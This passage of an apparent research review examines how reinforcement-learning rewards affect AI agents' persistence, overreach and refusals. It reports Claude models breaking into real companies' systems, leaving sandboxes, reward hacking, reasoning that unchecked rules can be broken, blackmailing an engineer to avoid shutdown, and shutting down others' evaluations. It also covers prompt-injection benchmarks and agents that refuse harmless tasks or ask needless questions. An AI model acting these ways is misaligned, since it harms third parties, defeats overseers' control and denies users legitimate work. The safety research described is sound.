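Success rewards may partly explain the greater persistence that OpenAI suggests as the cause. Stopping at an obstacle earns no reward, so training should make the agent keep trying, and some of the remaining ways to succeed will involve files, machines or credentials that the user never mentioned. A persistent agent can still keep trying within the permitted routes, and the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a more capable model can stay within its limits on hard tasks.

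Prompts and permissions can also limit the damage without changing the model. A sandbox should have stopped most of the July deletions, and a statement of scope reduced overreach in all three models that Qu and colleagues tested with and without one. Neither would necessarily have prevented the mistake with the virtual machines, because the user had already named the machines to delete and Sol had access to delete others.

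A developer could isolate the effect of success rewards by training two copies of a coding model on the same tasks, with a simulated user in every rollout. One copy would earn reward only for passing the tests, while the other would also lose reward for reverting the user's edits or acting outside the request. Testing both copies and the starting model with the same prompts and permissions would show whether the success reward alone increased overreach and how much the penalty reduced it.

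## Anthropic's inquiry into reckless persistence in Claude

OpenAI's system cards describe what its models did but not what happened during training. Anthropic searched the training transcripts of its Claude models for the source of a similar problem after models it was testing for hacking skill broke into real organizations' systems. In two cases, the break-in came after the model's assigned task had become impossible.

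### The four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information, the "flag". The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. No prompt stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

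Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. One of the systems that installed it leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, then broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for it. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name, downloading user data and deleting an account. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and later took control of a stranger's machine.

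In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was part of the exercise. It now sees two kinds of misalignment. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. Recklessness means still trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic has also given METR, an independent AI safety research organization, wide access for an investigation that was due to last eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so everything known about the causes so far comes from Anthropic. METR has published two other pieces of work on Anthropic since the agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal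 Anthropic report from August. The other, a November report on how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Tasks that could not be finished or stopped

In the Opus 4.6 run, the model was cautious at first and tried to abort when it recognized that it had made the task impossible, but the abort command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. The model tried to give up seven more times and looked for other routes to the flag between attempts. The session ended only when it had used up its allowance of text.

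The research model had no way to stop either, so Anthropic tested whether it would have used one. The researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, with new instructions allowing it to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. When restarted from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When restarted from a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of reruns.

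The model's persistence therefore depended heavily on whether it had an acceptable way to stop. An outcome reward doesn't provide one, so a model trained on such rewards might learn to treat every unfinished task as a failure unless told otherwise. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because it changed the instructions, not the training.

Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45 percent of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real and public stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

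Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. The reruns may exaggerate the effect, since each began partway through a transcript that already contained misbehavior.

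Opus 4.7 responded more to signs about permission than to signs that its target was real. It acted against the real company's system in about 69 percent of reruns, and in 67 percent when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol likewise followed written boundaries more reliably than those it had to infer.

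### Replicating the behavior

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation to compare models from the start of a task. One was a capture-the-flag task misconfigured so that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Severe harm in this test included deceiving a person, planting a malicious file or breaking into a third party's system. A second test gave models ordinary software and data work that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

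| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the first. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most willing to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often.

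The absolute rates are probably too high. Another model ran the capture-the-flag scenarios and tried to provoke misbehavior, and nobody knows how often real users give agents tasks like these. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves badly only when it has correctly recognized a simulation is less dangerous than the table suggests, but in the July incidents, models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

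### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic concentrated its search on biased reasoning, which it found especially concerning in the Mythos 5 incident. To measure how prone different models were to biased reasoning, it first ran eleven models, going back to Claude 4, through 12 simulated scenarios five times each. A model graded their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5's average fell from 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end.

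Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning when it trained these models, so it could not have tuned them to this test. However, it built the scenarios to bring out the behavior in Mythos 5 and other released models. If it relied mainly on older models when building them, the newer ones may look better than they are.

The researchers next searched the reinforcement learning transcripts. A classifier flagged training episodes in which the model recognized a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The table shows the share of all episodes flagged at three stages of training.

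| Stage | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Middle | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Late | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of these cases were mild. In 42 percent of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for a violation. In one episode, it acknowledged that force-quitting a program technically broke the rules but did it anyway because the grading checked only the final state of a file. In another 13 percent, it found a loophole. In nearly 19 percent, the model instead invented an excuse to give up.

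Anthropic also looked for the pattern seen in the incident, in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior by saying that its environment was simulated. This occurred in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in a group of computer-use tasks. Some of those tasks were broken, so the intended solution was unavailable, and the model tried to finish them by fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords or bypassing logins.

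Within this group of tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late in training. Mythos 5.1 ended at 0.022 percent. Opus 5 ended at 0.21 percent, higher than Mythos 5, even though Opus 5 behaved much better in the replications. The rate in training is therefore a poor predictor of how a finished model behaves. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

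### What a steady rate rules out

Reinforcement learning compounds small advantages. Suppose, for illustration, that a behavior appears in 2 percent of rollouts and each update raises its odds by a tenth of a percent. After 5,000 updates, it would appear in about 75 percent of rollouts. A behavior that regularly earns more reward than the alternatives should therefore become much more common over a long training run. Biased reasoning stayed level in three of the five models and declined in the other two, which is good evidence that training did not, on the whole, reward it.

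The total can stay steady while individual categories change in opposite directions. If training rewarded a model for ignoring rules that the tests did not check and penalized it for inventing excuses to give up, the first behavior could become more common while the second became rarer. Tracking each category separately through training would reveal this. The mix of tasks also differed between models, so the table is more useful for tracking one model over time than for comparing models.

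The steady rate of biased reasoning is much weaker evidence about recklessness, because the classifier detected arguments about constraints and a reckless model may not make any. Opus 4.7 questioned whether it was authorized in only 1.5 percent of reruns. If training taught a model to push ahead without considering the limits of its task, biased reasoning could fall while recklessness increased. The two also differed in the tests, where Opus 4.6 was among the worst models for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often as Mythos 5.

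Persistence is also usually desirable in training, where trying another approach after a failed test breaks no rule. If that habit carried over to a task where the next approach involves using someone else's computer, searching the training transcripts for misconduct would not reveal the cause, because the transcripts would contain no misconduct.

Anthropic suspects that flawed rewards explain much of the difference between models in the sandbox test. It mainly suspects reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a weakness in the check instead of doing the task. The company trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a task that could not be completed honestly. The variant attacked a simulated copy of Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while eight released models never did. This is strong evidence that rewards can make a model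 cross boundaries it never encountered in training. But because Anthropic deliberately encouraged cheating, the experiment does not show how much ordinary rewards for success contribute to this behavior.

### Training Claude to accept failure

Anthropic had a possible remedy before it released Mythos 5. It had made ordinary training tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around it. OpenAI used a similar idea in its impossible tasks for GPT-5.

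Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early forms of these environments, while the second left them out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy.

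The concern about laziness was reasonable in principle, because rewarding models for declining unanswerable math problems had lowered their accuracy on answerable ones. After further experiments, Anthropic no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of laziness. It calls removing them a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behavior.

In a later experiment, researchers started from a checkpoint halfway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, where the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2. In the released model, whose training continued from there, the score fell to about 4.1. In another copy, trained with a broader set of alignment environments, it fell to about 2.8. The score improved in both, so reinforcement learning as a whole was not making biased reasoning worse. The additional environments roughly doubled the improvement.

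This comparison is the closest the inquiry comes to a controlled test of a cause. But it measured biased reasoning, not reckless actions, and the released model's training may have differed in other ways, such as the penalty on questions. The result also doesn't show that success rewards caused the problem. Rewarding a model for accepting failure could improve its behavior whether other rewards had taught it to persist or it had never learned when to stop.

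### Missing safety training as a rival explanation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier failure that seemed better explained by missing safety training. In fictional ethical dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, whether training on other tasks had generalized badly, or whether safety training had never covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on patterns from pretraining.

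They concluded that the third cause was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while the dilemmas required the model to act through tools. The model seemed to treat a dilemma prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as a fictional AI might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

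Several experiments reduced misaligned behavior by adding training data to fill the gap. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 percent, but the rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behavior. A much smaller set of chats in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas produced the same improvement. Separately, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

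The researchers took existing safety-training chats containing harmful requests and added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The requests stayed the same and the tools weren't useful, but models trained on this mixture improved faster on the dilemmas. Just showing a model a tool can weaken its refusals, so it makes sense that training with tools in view would strengthen them.

To test whether such gains last, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning. One was a baseline, and the other three had first learned from the documents about Claude's character. Those three kept their advantage over the baseline throughout, and all four became better aligned. The researchers take this as evidence that neither safety rewards nor training on other tasks had caused the original failure.

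The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. The reinforcement learning used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it could not show what rewards for finishing coding or computer tasks would do. Anthropic's released models provide some evidence, because they are also trained on such tasks. Opus 4.5, the first trained with the new methods throughout, never misbehaved in these dilemmas. Mythos 5, a later model, still behaved recklessly in July's incidents, so success on one kind of test did not prevent failure on another. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

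Success rewards and missing safety training could also work together. The rewards would push the model to continue, and no safety training would counter that push. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to measure recklessness before and after reinforcement learning on task success alone. If missing safety training were the whole explanation, the model would be about as reckless before that stage as after it. Keeping the model close to its starting point would then not help, because the starting model would never have learned caution with tools.

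### Destructive actions across Claude versions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, covers destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, reports that the final model failed 0.8 percent of the time in a test with simulated production systems, compared with 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 25.0 percent for Opus 4.5. In a second test, the model continued sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of cases under two test conditions, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. Neither figure can serve as a general rate of destructive behavior, because the model's failure rate was more than 20 times as high on the second test as on the first.

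Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had caused more serious trouble. When a user asked one to end a single evaluation, it shut down every user's evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic was fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing hidden goals. It also found that steering the model's activations toward calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering toward frustration or caution had the opposite effect. Some reckless behavior may therefore come from failing to stop and think, which a search for faulty arguments would miss.

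Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 rated the model slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. It reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. But Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. After the incidents, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in the card for Mythos 5.1, up from very low.

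Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping its sandbox. Mythos 5.2, the newest model, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The test measures willingness to cross a boundary, which is related to destructiveness but not the same.

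Anthropic published a similar evaluation, Siren, in November. It gives models routine maintenance tasks, some of them impossible without leaving the sandbox. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the four newest models misused what they found outside in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2's use of these resources declined during reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can make a model more careful if its rewards favor care. Anthropic had added training against such behavior to SFT and some reinforcement learning environments. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped lead the work, said this could be a main reason for the improvement.

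The newest models were also more likely to suspect a test, raising the possibility in 43 to 67 percent of Siren scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 percent for the two older models. The researchers do not know how much of the caution comes from that suspicion. Giving models a tool to report the sandbox's weakness reduced escapes by 7 to 33 percentage points. Like the research model that gave up once it was allowed to, these models overstepped less often when they had an acceptable alternative.

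## Agents trained with refusal examples or refusal rewards

Developers who expect success rewards to erode caution can train the model on examples of refusal before reinforcement learning begins and hope the effect lasts, or they can change the reward so that refusing or asking earns as much as finishing the task. Kang and colleagues took the first approach with SCOPE, a desktop agent trained on tasks such as sorting spreadsheets. Other groups have taken the second approach.

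### Eighty-one refusals

SCOPE starts from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that completed 41.8 percent of the ordinary desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Kang and colleagues first trained it with SFT on 2,740 recorded attempts. In 2,199 of them, an agent completes an ordinary task. In another 460, the agent avoids a planted hazard, such as a fake dialog box or a note containing malicious instructions, and still finishes the task. In the remaining 81, it refuses because the request is harmful or because there is no safe way to finish.

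They measured safety with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks introduced in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). In each task, the user's instruction is harmless but carrying it out can do harm. For example, the agent may have to log in on a phishing page or forward a document that contains passwords. An agent's attack-avoidance rate is the share of tasks in which it does none of the harm that the benchmark's designers listed. Qwen3.5-9B began at 5 percent.

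Kang and colleagues then varied the mixture of examples while keeping the number of training steps the same.

| Examples used in SFT | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger share of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
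| All three types | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Training the model to complete ordinary tasks barely improved safety. Removing the 81 refusals, which make up only 3 percent of the full training mixture, lowered avoidance from 66.3 to 13.0 percent. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model could already word a refusal, but that training on task completion had not taught it when to stop.

A reward alone might not have taught refusal if the model never refused in its rollouts. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which trains models to abandon hopeless reasoning, found that its starting models never refused. It therefore turned their failed attempts into example refusals, trained on them, and also changed the reward.

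### Ordinary tasks after the refusals

Kang and colleagues next applied GRPO, without a KL penalty, to a separate pool of 961 ordinary tasks. Task success rose from 49.72 to 54.17 percent, while attack avoidance fell from 66.3 to 64.3 percent.

This supports the view that on-policy training mostly preserves behavior it does not reward. The training tasks had legitimate solutions and no planted hazards, so they gave the agent no reason to refuse. A rollout that refused would have scored below the group mean whenever another rollout succeeded, but that refusal would have been a mistake. Any loss of caution on hazardous tasks had to be a side effect of training on these harmless ones, and that effect appears to have been small. The backup task is different because its training includes the situation in which the agent should ask a question.

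The evidence comes from one short run of at most 100 updates with 32 rollouts each, or at most 3,200 rollouts. The learning rate was a fifteenth of the SFT stage's. By comparison, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million rollouts. Erosion too slow to notice in SCOPE's run could matter in one that long.

The measured changes are also imprecise. A two-point drop on OS-BLIND is six tasks. If the before and after scores were independent samples, the margin of error on the change would be about plus or minus eight points. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks. The gain in task success, about 16 of 361 tasks, is similarly uncertain. If the model learned little from reinforcement learning, we would expect it to stay cautious.

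SCOPE's design includes a reward that could have protected caution more directly. For a task with a planted hazard, it multiplies two scores:

reward = task score × safety score

The reward is a task score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplied by a safety score, which is 0 if the hazard detector catches the agent and 1 otherwise. An agent that does nothing and one that finishes recklessly both get 0, whereas averaging the scores would give each half the maximum reward. Like OpenAI's reward for leaving a user's edits in place, the product therefore favors finishing safely over stopping.

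This product describes what Kang and colleagues required of the recorded examples. They created 914 tasks with hazards and kept the 460 attempts that both recognized the hazard and finished safely. Their reinforcement learning didn't use the product and included only ordinary tasks. SCOPE therefore doesn't show how reinforcement learning on hazardous tasks would affect refusals, under either the product or a plain completion reward. Training on the hazardous tasks with the completion score alone would be a harder test, because an agent could sometimes click a fake dialog box and still pass.

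### Failures that count as avoidance

OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided if the agent refuses, finishes safely, or gets lost before it can do any harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their avoidance rate combines these outcomes.

Ding and colleagues also measure how often agents attempt tasks without explicitly refusing. The open computer-use agents they tested attempted every task, so they never avoided an attack by refusing. One of them, OpenCUA-72B, did less harm than a smaller version in two categories, apparently because it became confused over several steps.

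Kang and colleagues don't report this attempt rate for SCOPE, so the small drop after reinforcement learning is hard to interpret. A more capable agent fails less often by accident, so its avoidance rate could fall even if it is equally willing to refuse. It could also refuse less but finish safely more often, leaving the avoidance rate almost unchanged.

*SEAM* (2026) shows that a low harm rate, taken alone, can make a stuck agent look careful. It tests computer-use agents on hazardous tasks and on harmless versions of those tasks. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action in 0.2 percent of hazardous runs, but in 93 percent of them it kept repeating actions until it reached the step limit.

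### Execute, refuse or verify

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) rewarded caution directly. Under their three-way classification, the agent should carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before acting on sensitive ones. For training, they used a DeepSeek model to generate 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs, some of which contain malicious instructions.

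If the output has the correct format, the reward is 1 for the right type of response and 0 otherwise. On a malicious request, the agent must clearly refuse and call no tool. On a sensitive request, it must ask the user before acting and obey the answer, which is a random "yes" or "no" from a simulated user. The agent can earn the full reward even if the answer is no, but it earns nothing if it acts without asking. On a benign request, it earns the reward by making a tool call without asking first.

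An agent that is unsure which type it faces scores best by choosing the response that fits the most likely type. Every mistake scores 0, so deleting the wrong folder scores the same as asking an unnecessary question.

The table shows the percentage of correct responses on Sha and colleagues' own malicious and sensitive requests. It also shows accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and its BFCL-Live section, which test ordinary tool use.

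| Model and training | Malicious | Sensitive | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 0.9 | 0 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B, risky user requests only | 99.2 | 98.9 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B, risky requests and tool outputs | 99.9 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, before | 5.6 | 0 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| 14B, risky user requests only | 97.3 | 99.7 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
| 14B, risky requests and tool outputs | 99.2 | 86.2 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

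Sha and colleagues' agents learned to refuse and ask almost perfectly on requests much like those in training. The 14B model's score on their test of ordinary requests also rose, from 75.0 to 94.6. But it lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, which contradicts their conclusion that the training preserves usefulness.

The reward for benign requests may explain this difference. It requires a well-formed tool call but doesn't check whether the agent chose the right tool and arguments, so an agent could earn the reward and still do badly on a benchmark that checks both. Needless refusals and confirmations could also have contributed, but Sha and colleagues don't say how many of the failures were of those kinds.

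Caution did not transfer reliably between types of threat. On InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in tool outputs, training on user requests alone raised the 14B model's attack success rate from 12.4 to 51.4 percent. Adding malicious tool outputs to the training reduced it to 3.0 percent. But the model's score on a public set of risky user requests fell from 88.8 to 43.5, not far above its original 31.9.

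In one example of successful training, a system administrator asks the agent to remove the temporary files in `/tmp/old_cache`, and the agent asks for approval because deletion is irreversible. The administrator had already named the folder, so the question may add little. In the backup task, the agent would learn from the answer which folder to delete. The reward does not distinguish between these two kinds of question.

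### Comparing whole attempts

If each attempt gets a single score, an agent that refuses a harmful request immediately may score no better than one that complies for several steps and then stops. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to compare whole attempts at the same task. In its method, MOSAIC, the agent can write a safety check after planning each step, and then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. Refusing is also a tool call, which records a reason and ends the attempt.

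The agent makes four attempts at each task, and GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. The six comparisons always yield 6 points in total, so the average is 1.5 per attempt. On this part of the reward, a refusal scores above the group mean if it wins more than half of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Separate terms reward correct format and penalize length.

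GPT-4o's instructions are to favor immediate refusal of harmful requests and penalize refusal of harmless ones, but it does not always do so. In one training example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a research file earned 2.5 points, the one that refused, saying the task required professional expertise, earned 2, and the two that answered without using tools earned 1 and 0.5. This part of the reward therefore encouraged the agent to refuse a harmless request.

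Agarwal and colleagues trained three open models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 harmful, harmless and mixed tasks. They measured refusals on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones of similar difficulty. They measured task completion on harmless tasks from Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks, before → after | Refused harmless tasks, before → after | Completed harmless tasks, before → after |
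|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

Training made Phi-4 less cautious, although the reward allowed for refusal. Before training, the model refused 43 percent of the harmless tasks, so there were many mistaken refusals to correct. Training also slightly reduced its refusals of harmful tasks and raised the success rate of direct attacks through the prompt from 19 to 28 percent.

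Qwen3-4B-Thinking completed many more tasks but also refused harmless ones more often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the higher completion rate to fewer unproductive reasoning loops, so the gain may come from training the model to be concise rather than from better judgment about safety.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B without the separate safety check, and with GPT-4o scoring each attempt separately.

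| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 13% | 90% |
| No separate safety check | 59% | 7% | 94% |
| Attempts scored separately | 79% | 10% | 89% |
| Full method | 87% | 15% | 84% |

Among the trained versions, those that refused more harmful tasks also refused more harmless ones and completed fewer of them. Compared with the version without a safety check, the full method's refusal rate was 28 percentage points higher on harmful tasks but only 8 points higher on harmless ones. Agarwal and colleagues present the comparison mainly as evidence that the safety check and pairwise judging make the agent safer. The comparison supports that claim, but it also shows that some of the extra refusals were mistaken.

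### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores four aspects of each attempt: the choice of tools, the information given to the tools, the final response and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 writes a checklist for every training task. Programs check nearly every item, while a separate model decides whether a response is a refusal. Each aspect receives a score from −1 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of the four scores.

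The weights depend on the type of task. For harmful tasks, helpfulness has no weight. For harmless tasks, it has a weight of 3, and the other aspects have 0.5 each. For sensitive tasks, the three safety aspects have weights of 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and helpfulness has 2.5, for a total of 8.5.

Suppose an agent stops on a sensitive task, passing every safety check but failing on helpfulness. Its reward is (6 − 2.5) ÷ 8.5, or about 0.41. Completing the task safely earns 1, while completing it but failing every safety check earns about −0.41. Stopping therefore scores between safe and unsafe completion, whereas SCOPE's product would give both stopping and unsafe completion 0.

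The training set contained 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and 118 harmless ones. Loye and colleagues compare their reward with a simpler one adapted from Sha and colleagues that has no option to ask for confirmation. The table gives harm scores on AgentHarm's malicious requests instead of refusal rates. It also gives average risk, which combines four safety benchmarks. Lower is better for both harm scores and average risk.

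| Model and reward | Harm score | Average risk | Tool-use accuracy (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 52.9 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, simpler reward | 0.0 | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, RUBAS | 0.0 | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 57.8 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, simpler reward | 1.0 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, RUBAS | 0.0 | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before | 23.6 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
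| GLM-4.7-Flash, simpler reward | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, RUBAS | 2.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

For plainly malicious requests, the simpler reward worked about as well as RUBAS, which had clearly lower average risk only on Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the simpler reward appeared safer but destroyed the model's ability to use tools. The model's outputs became repetitive or contained no tool calls, and this happened again in two further runs. A model that cannot act will do well on many safety tests, and OS-BLIND's avoidance rate has a milder form of this problem.

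Loye and colleagues also removed each aspect of the reward one at a time. Without the score for the final response, the safety score (100 minus average risk) fell by 12.0 points, and without the score for tool choice it fell by 5.7. Removing the helpfulness score made the agent slightly safer but lowered tool-use accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing the score for information given to tools raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered tool-use accuracy by 3.8. The last result suggests that the agent seemed safer partly because it used its tools less competently.

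Training by imitation harmed the model more in this study than in SCOPE. Loye and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on safe attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its tool-use accuracy fell to 57.6 percent, and the success rate of attacks hidden in tool outputs rose from 5.5 to 21.9 percent. This fits the evidence that on-policy training causes less forgetting, but the examples also lacked SCOPE's large share of ordinary tasks. Teaching caution by example may therefore work better when most of the examples show ordinary tasks.

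One test case resembles the backup task. A user asks an agent to clear "unnecessary files and apps" from a phone. Agents trained with SFT and the simpler reward deleted a camera app and a banking app, but the RUBAS agent asked which apps to remove. Loye and colleagues say it recognized the risk of losing data, but its written reasoning doesn't mention that risk. It asked because it wrongly concluded that it couldn't check the apps' sizes, which the search tool would have given. The question was sensible, but the agent may not ask in a similar case if it concludes that it has the information it needs.

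### Needless refusal

Rewarding refusal can make agents refuse too much, and these studies provide some evidence of this. In SCOPE, replacing the examples of safe continuation with more refusals lowered success on ordinary tasks from 49.7 to 43.2 percent and left attack avoidance almost unchanged. Even the original 81 refusals may have lowered success on ordinary tasks. The mixture without them completed 53.2 percent, 3.5 points more than the full mixture, though that difference could be due to chance.

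The loss in performance on ordinary tasks varies too much to be an unavoidable result of rewarding refusal. On BFCL, RUBAS lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 2.8 points, while Sha and colleagues' method lowered their 14B model's by 28.2. MOSAIC more than halved Phi-4's needless refusals. As with unanswerable problems in mathematics training, the result depends on whether the model can distinguish tasks it should refuse from tasks it should complete, and whether the reward for ordinary work is strong and accurate enough to balance the reward for refusing.

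Needless refusals also appear without any training. When Agarwal and colleagues used a prompt to give GPT-5 the safety check and refusal tool from MOSAIC, its refusals rose from 0 to 91 percent on harmful tasks and from 0 to 24 percent on harmless ones. In Sha and colleagues' study, the untrained defense, Prompt Guard, lowered the 14B model's score on their test of ordinary requests from 75.0 to 4.3.

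Most of these benchmarks probably miss some overcautious refusals. BFCL consists of routine tool calls, but an overcautious agent is more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. AgentHarm's matched pairs and *SEAM*'s twins test for this more directly. Claude Opus 5 stopped on 23.8 to 32.5 percent of the harmless tasks in *SEAM*. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and fully complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

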